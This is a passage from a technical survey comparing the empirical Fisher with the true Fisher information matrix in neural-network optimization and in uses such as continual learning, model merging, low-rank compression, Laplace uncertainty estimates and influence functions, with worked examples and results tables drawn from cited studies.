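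| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19.5 | 490.5 | 2.2 | 9.96 | 196 |
| 1 | −3 | 18 | 2.2 | 1.17 | 7.2 |
| 2.3 | 0.25 | 1.165 | 2.2 | 2.09 | 0.47 |

The gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the best fit, but far away EF grows with the square of that distance, so the steps are tiny. From θ = 10, the first step is only 0.04 long, and it takes more than 90 steps to come within 0.5 of the best fit. From θ = 2.3, the step is too long and overshoots to 2.09, slightly farther from the best fit of 2.2 than where it started. Closer to the minimum, EF is about 1.44, so each step is 2.5/1.44 = 1.74 times the correct length. θ then alternates between the two sides of the best fit, and its error shrinks by only about a quarter per step.

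No single step size fixes both problems. A step size of 196 would move θ from 10 to the best fit in one step, but it would move θ from 2.3 to about −40.

### A fixed step size may never converge

Martens proves a stronger result with the earlier example of one weight and a single target of 0, where F = 1 and EF = θ². A natural-gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − α, so it converges for any step size α between 0 and 2. The EF step is

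θ → θ − α/θ.

With α = 0.1 and a start at θ = 1, six steps bring θ to −0.0016. The seventh throws it to about 64.

The same problem affects methods that raise EF to a power ξ between ½ and 1 before inverting it. Their step multiplies θ by 1 − α|θ|^(−2ξ). When |θ|^(2ξ) is less than α/2, this factor is below −1, so the step moves θ farther from the minimum. With a fixed α, θ cannot converge unless it lands exactly on 0. With ξ = ½, every step has length α, and θ eventually jumps back and forth across 0.

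Damping, which adds a constant λ to EF, restores convergence here if α is less than 2λ. But near the minimum, λ is much larger than θ², so the method becomes ordinary gradient descent with step size α/λ. Martens suggests that averaging EF over all past steps may also help, because the average shrinks slowly.

The example is extreme because it has no noise and the model can fit its only target exactly. In the two-point example, no single θ fits both data points exactly, so EF is still 1.44 at the minimum. This is why a step size of 1 eventually works there.

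### Linear models with more than one weight

With several weights, EF can also change the direction of the step. Kunstner and colleagues plotted the steps for fitting a line to 1,000 points from y = 2 + 2x plus noise of variance 1. The natural gradient adapted to the curvature of the loss, but EF distorted the directions so much that its steps were worse than those of plain gradient descent.

The model in this experiment is well-specified, so EF and F nearly agree at the best fit. Away from the best fit, EF gives the most weight to inputs where the current line has the largest error, and those inputs change as the line moves.

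They also ran both methods on linear models for standard data sets, using the full gradient and starting from zero weights. For each method they chose the step size and damping that gave the lowest loss after 100 steps. The next table lists the chosen step sizes. (The published table of data sets has its "features" and "samples" columns swapped. For example, a1a has 1,605 examples with 123 features each.)

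| Data set | Task | Examples | Features | Step size with F | Step size with EF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1a | Classification | 1,605 | 123 | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| BreastCancer | Classification | 683 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| Boston Housing | Regression | 506 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| Wine | Regression | 178 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.042 |
| Energy | Regression | 768 | 8 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Powerplant | Regression | 9,568 | 4 | 0.24 | 2,400 |
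| Yacht | Regression | 308 | 7 | 0.18 | 42 |

The best step size for F varies by a factor of 10 across the data sets, while the best step size for EF varies by a factor of more than 50,000. Someone using EF on a new problem would have little idea where to start searching for a step size.

On a1a, EF did about as well as F, partly because the predictions at the starting point were uniform. On BreastCancer, the EF steps had a good direction but a poor length. On Boston Housing, they sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. Both steps still reduce the loss to first order, since neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, but they can differ greatly in direction and length.

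In further runs on Boston Housing, Kunstner and colleagues kept the tuned settings and changed the starting point. EF performed almost as well as F when started near the minimum but was slow when started far from it, as in the two-point example.

Evidence from neural networks supports the same conclusion. Martens reports that Schraudolph (2002) and his own 2010 work on Hessian-free optimization both compared the EF with the GGN and found the GGN much better as a curvature matrix.

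### Why well-fitted examples dominate the step

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, trace the distortion to the effect of an EF step on each example. Let gₙ be the gradient of example n's loss. If the N gradients are linearly independent, as they usually are when a network has many more weights than there are examples in a batch, some vector d satisfies gₙᵀd = 1 for every n. Then

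EF d = (1/N) Σₙ gₙ(gₙᵀd) = (1/N) Σₙ gₙ = ∇L.

So d is the gradient preconditioned with EF. If EF has no inverse, this holds for the shortest such d. A step of −αd reduces every example's loss by the same amount, α, to first order, even if that loss is already almost zero. The projection of the step onto gₙ has length α/‖gₙ‖, so it is longest for the examples with the smallest gradients, which are usually those the network already fits well. Wu and colleagues call this the "inversely-scaled projection" issue.

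For squared error with one output, an EF step with α = 1 changes the prediction for example n by −1/rₙ, where rₙ is the residual. A Fisher step changes it by −rₙ, which removes the error. In the two-point example, a line with intercept 0.2 and slope 0.9 has residuals of 0.1 and −3 and an average loss of 2.25. The Fisher step makes both residuals zero. The EF step moves the first prediction by −10 and the second by only 0.33, which raises the loss to 26.3.

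A shorter step would not help much. To compare directions independently of length, Wu and colleagues use

γ(d) = √(dᵀF d) / |dᵀ∇L|.

The natural gradient has the smallest possible γ. If F describes the curvature of the loss, 1/(2γ²) is the largest reduction in loss along d. For the line above, the values are

| Direction | γ | Largest reduction in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural gradient | 0.47 | 2.25 |
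| Ordinary gradient | 0.56 | 1.59 |
| Gradient preconditioned with EF | 7.1 | 0.01 |

Even with the best step length, moving in the empirical Fisher direction reduces the loss by less than half a percent, although the direction's cosine with the natural gradient is 0.96. The two directions are similar in weight space but change the predictions very differently, so a high cosine alone does not make the empirical Fisher a good substitute for the true Fisher.

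### The improved empirical Fisher

To correct the scaling, Wu and colleagues divide each example's outer product by the squared length of the gradient of its loss with respect to the outputs:

iEF = (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ / ‖∂ℓ/∂fₙ‖².

The improved empirical Fisher (iEF) divides each example's term in the empirical Fisher by ‖∂ℓ/∂fₙ‖², the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. Backpropagation already computes this gradient. An iEF step reduces the loss of example n in proportion to ‖∂ℓ/∂fₙ‖², so well-fitted examples no longer dominate. For squared error with one output, the division cancels the squared residual, and iEF equals the true Fisher.

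For cross-entropy the two still differ. If a two-class network gives the labelled class a probability of 1 − ε, the factor multiplying the outer product of the Jacobian is 1 in iEF, compared with ε(1 − ε) in F and ε² in EF. So iEF gives confident examples too much weight, not too little. Take two examples with independent Jacobians and ε equal to 0.1 and 0.01. A step with α = 1 raises the log-odds of the correct classes by these amounts:

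| Matrix | Example with ε = 0.1 | Example with ε = 0.01 | Share of the best possible reduction, at the best step length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 1.11 | 1.01 | 100% |
| EF | 10 | 100 | 31% |
| iEF | 0.1 | 0.01 | 93% |

The iEF step does little for the second example, but the loss there is already small, so little is gained by the EF step, which puts most of its length into that example. iEF can therefore work well as a preconditioner even though it estimates the size of F poorly. That error might matter more in methods that use the matrix itself.

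Wu and colleagues tested the matrices in 15 settings where only a small number of weights are trained. They adapted T5-base, a language model, to seven language tasks using both prompt tuning, which learns a few artificial input vectors, and LoRA, which learns small additions to the weight matrices. They also used LoRA to adapt an image model to CIFAR100, a data set with 100 classes. At most stages of training, the EF direction had a worse γ than the ordinary gradient. The iEF direction had the best γ except near the start. The sampled Fisher, with one draw per input, usually came between iEF and EF.

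They then trained with each matrix, using almost no damping. The average test scores were

| Setting | AdamW or Adafactor | Ordinary gradient | EF | Sampled Fisher | iEF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, prompt tuning | 77.1 | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| T5, LoRA | 80.1 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Image model, LoRA | 93.9 | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

(AdamW and Adafactor are variants of the optimizer Adam.)

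Comparing the columns for EF and the sampled Fisher is the most direct test of how the labels matter, because the methods are otherwise the same. Replacing observed labels with sampled ones raised the score by 13 to 62 points. The sampled Fisher still did no better than the ordinary gradient on T5 with LoRA, but a single draw estimates F poorly when the network is confident. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on each of the 160 examples in a batch, only 1.6 sampled labels on average differ from the observed ones. On the other examples, the sampled Fisher and EF are identical, so the sampled Fisher has the same scaling problem. Averaging over many batches, as K-FAC does, would reduce this problem.

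These results also understate how well EF and the sampled Fisher work in ordinary practice, because the tests used almost no damping. When Wu and colleagues tuned the damping, EF could give a better direction than the ordinary gradient, and the sampled Fisher could match iEF. But the best damping changed greatly between tasks and during training, while iEF worked well with almost none.

### Is the empirical Fisher a correction for noise?

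Many successful optimizers use squared gradients at observed targets, so EF's poor approximation to F cannot fully explain how it behaves in optimization. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that EF may instead help with the noise in stochastic gradients.

Suppose that a program picks one training example at random and uses its gradient g as an estimate of ∇L. The mean of g is ∇L. Let C be its covariance matrix. The mean of ggᵀ is the average outer product over the training set, which is EF, so

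EF = C + ∇L∇Lᵀ.

If C has an inverse, a standard formula for inverting such a sum gives

EF⁻¹∇L = C⁻¹∇L / (1 + s), where s = ∇LᵀC⁻¹∇L.

Preconditioning the full gradient with EF therefore gives the same direction as preconditioning it with the noise covariance C. The step is short in directions where the gradients of individual examples vary a lot and long where they vary little. Le Roux, Manzagol and Bengio gave theoretical support for this in 2007, showing that preconditioning a stochastic gradient with C maximizes the probability that the step lowers the loss.

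The step length is harder to justify. To first order, an EF step with α = 1 reduces the average loss by s/(1 + s), which is always less than 1. At θ = 10 in the two-point example, the average loss is 76.5, but the step reduces it by only about 0.78.

A second argument asks how much to shrink a noisy gradient. For one weight, the factor D that minimizes the mean squared error between Dg and ∇L is

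D = (∇L)² / ((∇L)² + C) = (∇L)² / EF.

EF does appear in the denominator, but preconditioning with EF leaves out the numerator. In the two-point example this reverses the pattern:

| θ | C | (∇L)² | Best factor D | 1/EF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 110.25 | 380.25 | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 2.2 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The best factor by which to scale the gradient of a single example falls to zero at the minimum, where that gradient is pure noise. Dividing by the empirical Fisher instead makes the factor largest near the minimum.

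Kunstner and colleagues extend D to a full matrix, EF⁻¹∇L∇Lᵀ, and interpret it as EF preconditioning with a correction for length. But the matrix M that minimizes the mean squared error between Mg and ∇L is the transpose, ∇L∇LᵀEF⁻¹. Multiplying any g by this transpose gives a multiple of the full gradient ∇L, so the minimization doesn't justify following the direction EF⁻¹∇L. Computing the matrix also requires knowing ∇L in advance, a difficulty they acknowledge.

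The noise account is therefore a plausible justification for the direction of empirical Fisher steps when the gradients are noisy, but not for their length. It doesn't apply when the optimizer uses the full gradient, as in the runs on a1a and Boston Housing.

### Does Adam approximate the natural gradient?

Adam, the most widely used optimizer for neural networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. It changes the weight by −αm/√v, with a tiny constant added to the denominator. Kingma and Ba, who introduced Adam, described v as "an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix". With a batch size of 1, v estimates the diagonal of EF, but with larger batches it moves toward the square of the full gradient, as explained earlier.

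Kunstner and colleagues note that the square root in Adam avoids the inverse scaling of EF steps but widens the conceptual gap to the natural gradient. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, dividing by F makes their curvatures equal, while dividing by √F leaves a ratio of 10. But the square root removes inverse scaling, which is the worst problem with EF steps. When the gradient changes little from one step to the next, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so each weight moves by about α against the sign of its gradient. In the two-point example, the step would have the same length at θ = 10 as at θ = 2.3.

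In *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of the choice of statistic from the effects of the square root and the restriction to a diagonal. For linear regression with single-example gradients, they prove that Adam's scaling matches the inverse square root of the Fisher diagonal, up to constants that depend on the loss. When the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have no noise, the mean squared gradient for weight i lies between 2L Fᵢᵢ and 6L Fᵢᵢ, where L is the average loss. The targets therefore contribute mainly the factor L, which is the same for every weight, so a step-size schedule can absorb it. In this setting, the square root matters much more than whether the labels come from the data or the model.

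Restricting the Fisher to its diagonal can also slow optimization. One of their examples is a linear regression with two groups of d weights. The inputs in the first group are always identical, and those in the second are independent. Every diagonal entry of F is 1, so dividing the gradient by the diagonal changes nothing. But the curvature is d in the direction that moves all the weights in the first group together, which limits the step size to 2/d. With d = 100 and a step size of 0.01, the errors in the second group shrink by 1% per step, so reducing them a hundredfold takes about 460 steps, compared with one step using the full Fisher.

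With full gradients, Adam does much better than the diagonal Fisher on this problem. It divides each group's gradient by its current size, so the effective step size adjusts to the group's curvature, which Liu and colleagues call "auto-tuning". They also construct a non-convex variant of logistic regression where Adam's scaling beats the Gauss-Newton scaling even in the basis of the curvature matrix's eigenvectors. There, the Gauss-Newton method needs a small step size to remain stable far from the solution, which slows it down near the solution. In these cases, Adam does better because it departs from the natural gradient.

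Auto-tuning depends on the squared mean gradient in v, but in small batches the noise term C can be much larger. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Roulet and Agarwala (2025) in which keeping only the squared mean improved Adam at small batch sizes. This is evidence against the idea that Adam works because its denominator measures noise.

Momentum adds another difference, because both of Adam's averages include gradients from earlier weights. Paka-Hegde (2026), in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, measured γ for the complete update on four small problems. In a network with 692 weights, Adam's γ reached about 1,000, yet Adam had the lowest final training loss. Paka-Hegde interprets a γ of 0 as perfect alignment and a rising γ as drift from the natural gradient. But the smallest possible γ is 1/√(∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L), which grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero. In the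 two-point example, the exact natural gradient has a γ of 0.08 at θ = 10 and about 630 when θ is 0.001 from the best fit. Large values late in training may therefore only mean that Adam was close to a minimum. A fair test would divide Adam's γ by that of the natural gradient at the same weights.

### Shampoo, SOAP and full Gauss-Newton

Newer optimizers replace Adam's diagonal with a matrix for each layer. For a weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo accumulates L = Σ GGᵀ and R = Σ GᵀG over training steps and updates the weights with L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). SOAP runs Adam in the eigenbasis of Shampoo's matrices, which addresses the kind of problem that correlated weights cause for a diagonal method.

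Descriptions of these optimizers often blur the difference between the matrices. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes Shampoo as approximating "the Fisher information or the empirical covariance matrix". *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) states more specifically that Adam, Shampoo and SOAP all implicitly use the empirical Fisher in place of the true one. *DyKAF* (2025) derives Shampoo and SOAP from the "empirical Fisher", but uses that name for a sum of outer products of G over training steps. Since G is the mean gradient of a batch, the noise C has less weight in this sum than in EF, as with Adam's v.

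Shampoo also takes a square root, which is why its exponents are −1/4 on each side and not −1/2. If it used only the current gradient, with singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, its update would be

(US²Uᵀ)^(−1/4) USVᵀ (VS²Vᵀ)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ.

The update's nonzero singular values are all 1, whatever the size of the gradient. This is the matrix counterpart of moving each weight by the sign of its gradient, and the optimizer Muon uses the same update with momentum.

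These methods work well in practice. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) report in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that Shampoo won AlgoPerf, a recent competition for training algorithms, beating Adam by 28%. They study how much better an optimizer could do with the full GGN, which equals the true Fisher in their setting. The observed tokens therefore affect the gradient but not the preconditioner.

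They trained language models with 45 million and 150 million weights. To avoid building the matrix, they replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic, then used Muon to minimize the result. A line search chose how far to move toward the solution. With very large batches, the 150-million-weight model needed the following number of updates to reach a validation loss of 3.25:

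| Method | Updates |
| --- | --- |
| SOAP | 292 |
| GGN computed separately for each layer | 78 |
| Full GGN | 54 |

Each full-GGN update used 240 million tokens and about 1,800 inner steps of Muon, so the method is useful for testing what full-GGN updates can achieve but doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, it did about as well as SOAP.

The layer-by-layer version keeps most of the gain, so SOAP's disadvantage at large batch sizes does not come mainly from ignoring curvature between layers. It could come from the Kronecker approximation within each layer, the square root, the observed labels or the lack of a line search. Abreu and colleagues change all four at once, so their results show how much improvement is possible but not how much would come from sampling the labels.

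## Does the choice of matrix matter outside optimization?

Outside optimization, a program usually computes the Fisher once, after training, and often keeps only its diagonal. It then uses the matrix to help decide which weights to protect, average, remove or treat as uncertain.

Some of these methods need the actual size of the entries, while others need only their proportions. If EF were exactly c times F for some constant c, using it would have these effects:

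| Use | Role of the matrix | Effect of the factor c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning (removing weights) | Ranks the weights | None |
| Low-rank compression | Weights the errors within a layer | None |
| Merging several networks | Weights each network's parameters in an average | None if c is the same for every network |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Multiplies a penalty of strength λ | Dividing λ by c removes it |
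| Influence functions | Enters as the inverse of F + λI | Multiplying λ by c restores the ranking of the training examples |
| Laplace approximation | Enters as the inverse of NF plus a prior term | Changes the reported uncertainty |

EF is not an exact multiple of F, so even the ranking of weights by importance can differ between them. Suppose that one weight affects only an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.9. A second weight affects only an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.99, but the log-odds there are four times as sensitive to it. In F, the first weight contributes 0.09 to the diagonal and the second contributes 16 × 0.0099 = 0.158. In EF, the contributions are 0.01 and 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016, so the second weight now ranks below the first.

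### Continual learning

A network that trains on a new task often gets much worse at the tasks it learned before. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages this by adding a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)².

Here θ̂ is the vector of weights after training on the old task, Fᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the Fisher on the old data, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the off-diagonal entries of F were zero, the penalty would be approximately λ times the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the old inputs. EWC can also be interpreted as Bayesian inference that uses an approximate posterior from the old task as the prior for the new one.

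Van de Ven (2025) notes in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the original paper did not describe in detail how to compute F, and that no official code was released. Chaudhry and colleagues later recommended using the observed labels to save computation, and *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning* (2025) still describes this as a common method. The popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL instead square the gradient of a whole batch, which gives a biased estimate even of EF. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the version researchers use most.

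To compare the versions, van de Ven trained a small ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-10, which divides a set of images into five tasks with two classes each. Every task had its own output layer. The results are averages over 30 runs, each with the best λ for that version:

| Matrix in the penalty | Accuracy (± standard error) | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True Fisher, exact | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 972 s |
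| True Fisher, exact on 500 examples | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled Fisher | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Squared gradients of batches of 128 | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.53% ± 1.34 | 627 s |

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better, and that the advantage of sampled over observed labels is inconclusive. But the evidence for exact computation is also weak. It leads the empirical Fisher by 1.63 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs are independent, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 3.6 points. It also leads the sampled Fisher by 1.14 points, even though the sampled Fisher is an unbiased estimate of the exact matrix from the same images, so much of the 1.63-point gap could come from chance or sampling noise. If the versions shared random seeds, a paired analysis might settle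 the question. Each of the five penalties gains almost 14 points or more over no penalty, so using a penalty matters far more than the choice of matrix.

This benchmark also tests only part of the difference between F and EF, because each task has two classes. The two matrices weight the images differently, but EF leaves out none of the directions in F. With more classes, it can. The exact Fisher could have been computed here with one backward pass per image, so most of its extra training time was avoidable.

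On Split MNIST, a similar benchmark with handwritten digits, the versions' best accuracies were almost identical. Four of them scored 99.11% or 99.12%, and the exact Fisher on 500 examples scored 98.93%, while training without a penalty scored 85.41%. But the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. Using observed labels and squaring averaged gradients can each shrink the matrix.

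A value of λ copied from another paper can therefore make the penalty far too weak or too strong. Van de Ven advises researchers to state how they compute the Fisher and not to reuse λ across implementations. When compute is limited, he recommends computing the exact Fisher on fewer examples, which added 41 seconds to training on Split CIFAR-10.

### Which old examples the penalty protects

Retuning the penalty strength λ cannot correct the relative weights that the empirical Fisher (EF) gives to different examples. Wiest (2026) shows in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with EF penalizes the squared first-order change in each old example's loss. Well-fitted examples therefore contribute little to the penalty, although later training can still make the network forget them.

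Wiest replaces EF with Wu and colleagues' improved empirical Fisher (iEF), which divides each example's contribution by the squared length of its gradient with respect to the network's outputs. A small damping term, 1% of the median squared length, prevents division by zero.

In a small two-class network trained with 5% of its labels flipped, the flipped examples made up 78% of the trace of EF but only 5% of the trace of iEF. F does not use the training labels, so flipping them would not change it at fixed weights.

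The most careful test used ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings of objects, with λ chosen on validation data. iEF improved final accuracy by 2.00 percentage points across ten orderings of the classes (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07). On TRACE, a series of language tasks, the two matrices performed about equally.

Wiest also ran a broader comparison and reported the best configuration in each setting. In image segmentation, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.09 with no penalty, 0.09 with EF and 0.47 with iEF. In forecasting and image generation, EF had a slightly lower error than iEF. The weighting of examples can therefore make a large difference, but these results don't show that F would bring the same gains, because iEF is not the true Fisher.

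A better matrix cannot help if learning the old tasks does little to help with new ones. In experiments on EEG recordings, Peire and colleagues found that EWC reduced forgetting but did not significantly improve accuracy on people who were not in the training data. They argue that noisy recordings make EF worse, because a large diagonal entry can reflect either a consistent gradient or a highly variable one.

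### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Adam already stores a running average of squared batch gradients, v. *Fishers for Free?* tests whether this average, which the paper calls the "Squisher", can replace a separately computed Fisher diagonal. *Fishers for Free?* uses the word "Fisher" for EF, so the comparison is between EF and a cruder quantity that also uses observed labels. The main scores, in percent, are

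| Use | Networks or data | EF | Adam's average | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher merging | Eight T5 language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
| Merging by gradient matching | RoBERTa text classifiers | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain averaging) |
| Pruning 75% of the weights | VGG-13 image classifier | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep | BERT-Large language model | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
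| EWC | Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no penalty) |

The pruning method removes the weights with the smallest ½θᵢ²Fᵢᵢ, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if θᵢ became zero. The method for BERT-Large keeps the fine-tuned weights with the largest Fᵢᵢ and resets the others to their values before fine-tuning. Both methods depend only on how the weights are ranked, and in both, Adam's average did nearly as well as EF and much better than a random choice.

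Another test used the Fisher diagonal to describe a task and predict which other data set would be most useful to train on first. Among classification and regression tasks, the mean reciprocal rank of the best data set, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.42 with EF and 0.47 with Adam's average. Ranking the data sets by size gave 0.14. When the candidates also included question-answering data sets, EF scored 0.31 and Adam's average 0.26.

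The EWC results show what happens when the scale matters. With the λ chosen for EF, Adam's average gave 61.53% on Split CIFAR-100, no better than using no penalty. Multiplying the average by the number of training examples raised accuracy to 75.30%. (The text of the paper says that Adam's average did slightly better than EF on all three EWC benchmarks, but the published scores put it slightly behind on each.)

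Adam's average requires almost no extra computation. Computing EF for the eight T5 models took about eight hours, while loading the stored averages took less than a tenth of a second. But developers rarely release the optimizer's state with a trained model, so the averages are often unavailable. *Fishers for Free?* also does not test the true Fisher, so its results do not show whether sampling the labels would help in these applications.

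### Merging networks

Fisher merging combines networks that share an architecture, usually because they started from the same pretrained model, by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

θ̂ = (Σₖ Fₖ)⁻¹ Σₖ Fₖ θₖ,

where θₖ and Fₖ are the weights and the Fisher diagonal of network k. Each parameter thus stays closest to its value in the network that is most sensitive to it. Multiplying every Fₖ by the same constant changes nothing, but multiplying only one of them gives that network more or less influence.

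EF can introduce such differences between networks because it shrinks faster than F as the fit improves. Suppose a weight is 0 in one network and 1 in another, and the first network gives the correct classes a probability of 0.99 while the second gives them 0.9. With equal Jacobians and one log-odds output, the merged weight is 0.09/(0.0099 + 0.09) = 0.90 with F and 0.01/(0.0001 + 0.01) = 0.99 with EF. The better-fitted network's share of the average is therefore about 10% with F and 1% with EF.

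In the T5 experiment, the results of merging depended on when training stopped. With each network's final weights, Adam's average scored 58.0% and EF scored 53.6%. With the checkpoints that had the highest individual accuracies, Adam's average scored 55.1% and EF scored 59.0%. This reversal makes it hard to attribute either result to the matrix.

*Harnessing Optimization Dynamics* also uses Adam's averages, to merge five versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had trained one version each for mathematics, coding, general instructions, factual knowledge and precise instructions. Their method first ranks each weight's change during fine-tuning by (Δw)²v and reverses the changes with the lowest scores. It then averages the remaining changes, with √v in place of Fₖ. The average scores over five capabilities were

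| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.551 |
| Fisher merging with EF | 0.541 |
| Averaging weighted by √v, without selection | 0.536 |
| Selection by (Δw)²v, then plain averaging | 0.560 |
| Selection, then averaging weighted by √v | 0.582 |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 0.605 |

Curvature weights on their own did slightly worse than plain averaging. They helped only after the method had removed unimportant changes, a step that requires only a ranking. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics* suggests that this is because the five models had very similar patterns of v. If all the Fₖ are equal, they cancel in the merging formula and leave the plain average, whichever matrix one uses.

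The paper justifies v as a stand-in for curvature by assuming that the trained network's predicted probabilities match the true ones. That assumption is doubtful for a network that has memorized its training data. The ranking can still be useful if the assumption fails, and it worked better than ranking changes by size alone, especially when the method kept only 1–10% of them.

### Compressing language models

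Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix W with a matrix Ŵ that is the product of two thinner ones. To limit the effect on the model's predictions, several methods use the K-FAC factors A and B, built from a layer's inputs and output gradients, and minimize

‖B^(1/2) (W − Ŵ) A^(1/2)‖,

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm. A singular value decomposition gives the solution directly, and multiplying A or B by a constant doesn't change it.

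*Complete-SVD* compares three choices of B. One existing method, KFAC-SVD, uses the observed next token and so approximates EF. KL-SVD, which the paper introduces, uses the model's predicted probabilities and so approximates F. The paper's main proposal, also called Complete-SVD, gives every change in the logits equal weight. The researchers computed the factors on text from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, for which lower is better. When they kept 70% of the parameters in the compressed layers of Llama 3-8B, the results were

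| Weighting of logit changes | WikiText-2 | C4 | PTB | Average accuracy on six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed token (EF) | 19.4 | 151.3 | 253.5 | 40.7% |
| Predicted probabilities (F) | 16.0 | 103.0 | 172.7 | 45.6% |
| Equal | 16.8 | 95.3 | 123.7 | 44.2% |
| No compression | 6.1 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 63.3% |

This is one of the clearest cases in which the true Fisher does better than EF, although the EF figures come from an earlier paper. When the researchers ran all three methods themselves, with a different rank for each layer, the C4 perplexities were 82.8, 65.0 and 60.9, in the same order.

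The difference between F and EF is largest for Llama 3-8B. Across three models and two compression levels, with the same share of parameters kept in every layer, F gave higher task accuracy than EF in all six cases. It also gave lower perplexity in five cases on WikiText-2 and in four on C4. The differences between the methods nearly disappeared when ranks were chosen layer by layer and 90% of the parameters were kept.

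Equal weighting had the lowest perplexity in all six cases on C4 and PTB, the texts not used to compute the factors. A likely reason is that F gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability in WikiText-2, even if they are common elsewhere. F measures how much the predictions change on a given set of inputs, so it may not accurately predict how much they change on others.

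The way a program estimates EF can matter more than the labels. GFWSVD also uses EF, but estimates its factors from a limited number of gradients of whole sequences instead of single tokens. When the methods kept 90% of Llama 3-8B's parameters, GFWSVD had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 2,570, compared with 8.8 for KFAC-SVD and 8.3 for KL-SVD. The true Fisher takes more computation than EF. The estimator behind KL-SVD needs several backward passes per sequence (64 in the paper's standard setting for Complete-SVD), while EF needs one.

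### Uncertainty estimates

In the Laplace approximation, described earlier, the posterior covariance of the weights is

(NF + δI)⁻¹,

where δ is the inverse variance of the prior. Directions with a large Fisher value have little uncertainty because the data determine them well.

Using EF here can make a well-fitted network appear to have learned nothing. In the earlier example of a line that passes exactly through two data points, EF is zero, so the posterior is the same as the prior. With a prior variance of 1 for both the intercept and the slope, the variance of the prediction at x = 1 stays at 2 with EF but falls to 0.33 with F.

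Tuning δ corrects this only in part. If the matrix is too large by a factor c, the covariance becomes

(cNF + δI)⁻¹ = (1/c)(NF + (δ/c)I)⁻¹.

Multiplying δ by c restores the balance between the data and the prior, but every variance is still too small by a factor of c. Correcting that would require a second adjustable constant.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) lists the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) and the empirical Fisher as the common choices for this matrix, and uses the GGN. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* also uses the GGN. Since the GGN equals the true Fisher for squared error and cross-entropy, both papers use the true Fisher with those losses.

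*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) compares the GGN and EF directly. The method learns which image transformations, such as rotations, a network should ignore. It maximizes an approximate marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the weights. This objective increases with better fit and subtracts half the logarithm of the determinant of NF + δI, so the size of the matrix affects the result.

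The test used 5,000 images of clothing, randomly rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction. With K-FAC, EF could do as well as the GGN, and it needed less computation by a factor equal to the number of classes. But EF learned the wrong invariances with only the diagonal. Switching EF from K-FAC to a diagonal to save memory may therefore lead to the wrong invariances as well as less accurate uncertainty estimates.

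### Influence functions

Without retraining the network, influence functions estimate how a training example affected a prediction. Removing example n from the training set moves the best weights by approximately (1/N)H⁻¹gₙ, where gₙ is the gradient of that example's loss. The loss on a query with gradient g_q then changes by about (1/N) g_qᵀH⁻¹gₙ. Since H is too large to invert, researchers replace it with an approximation to F + λI.

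Much of this work uses the true Fisher. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies K-FAC to the GGN and says the empirical Fisher has less favorable properties. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) derives K-FAC for the Fisher of image-generating models. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that programs usually sample only one label per input, which adds some error.

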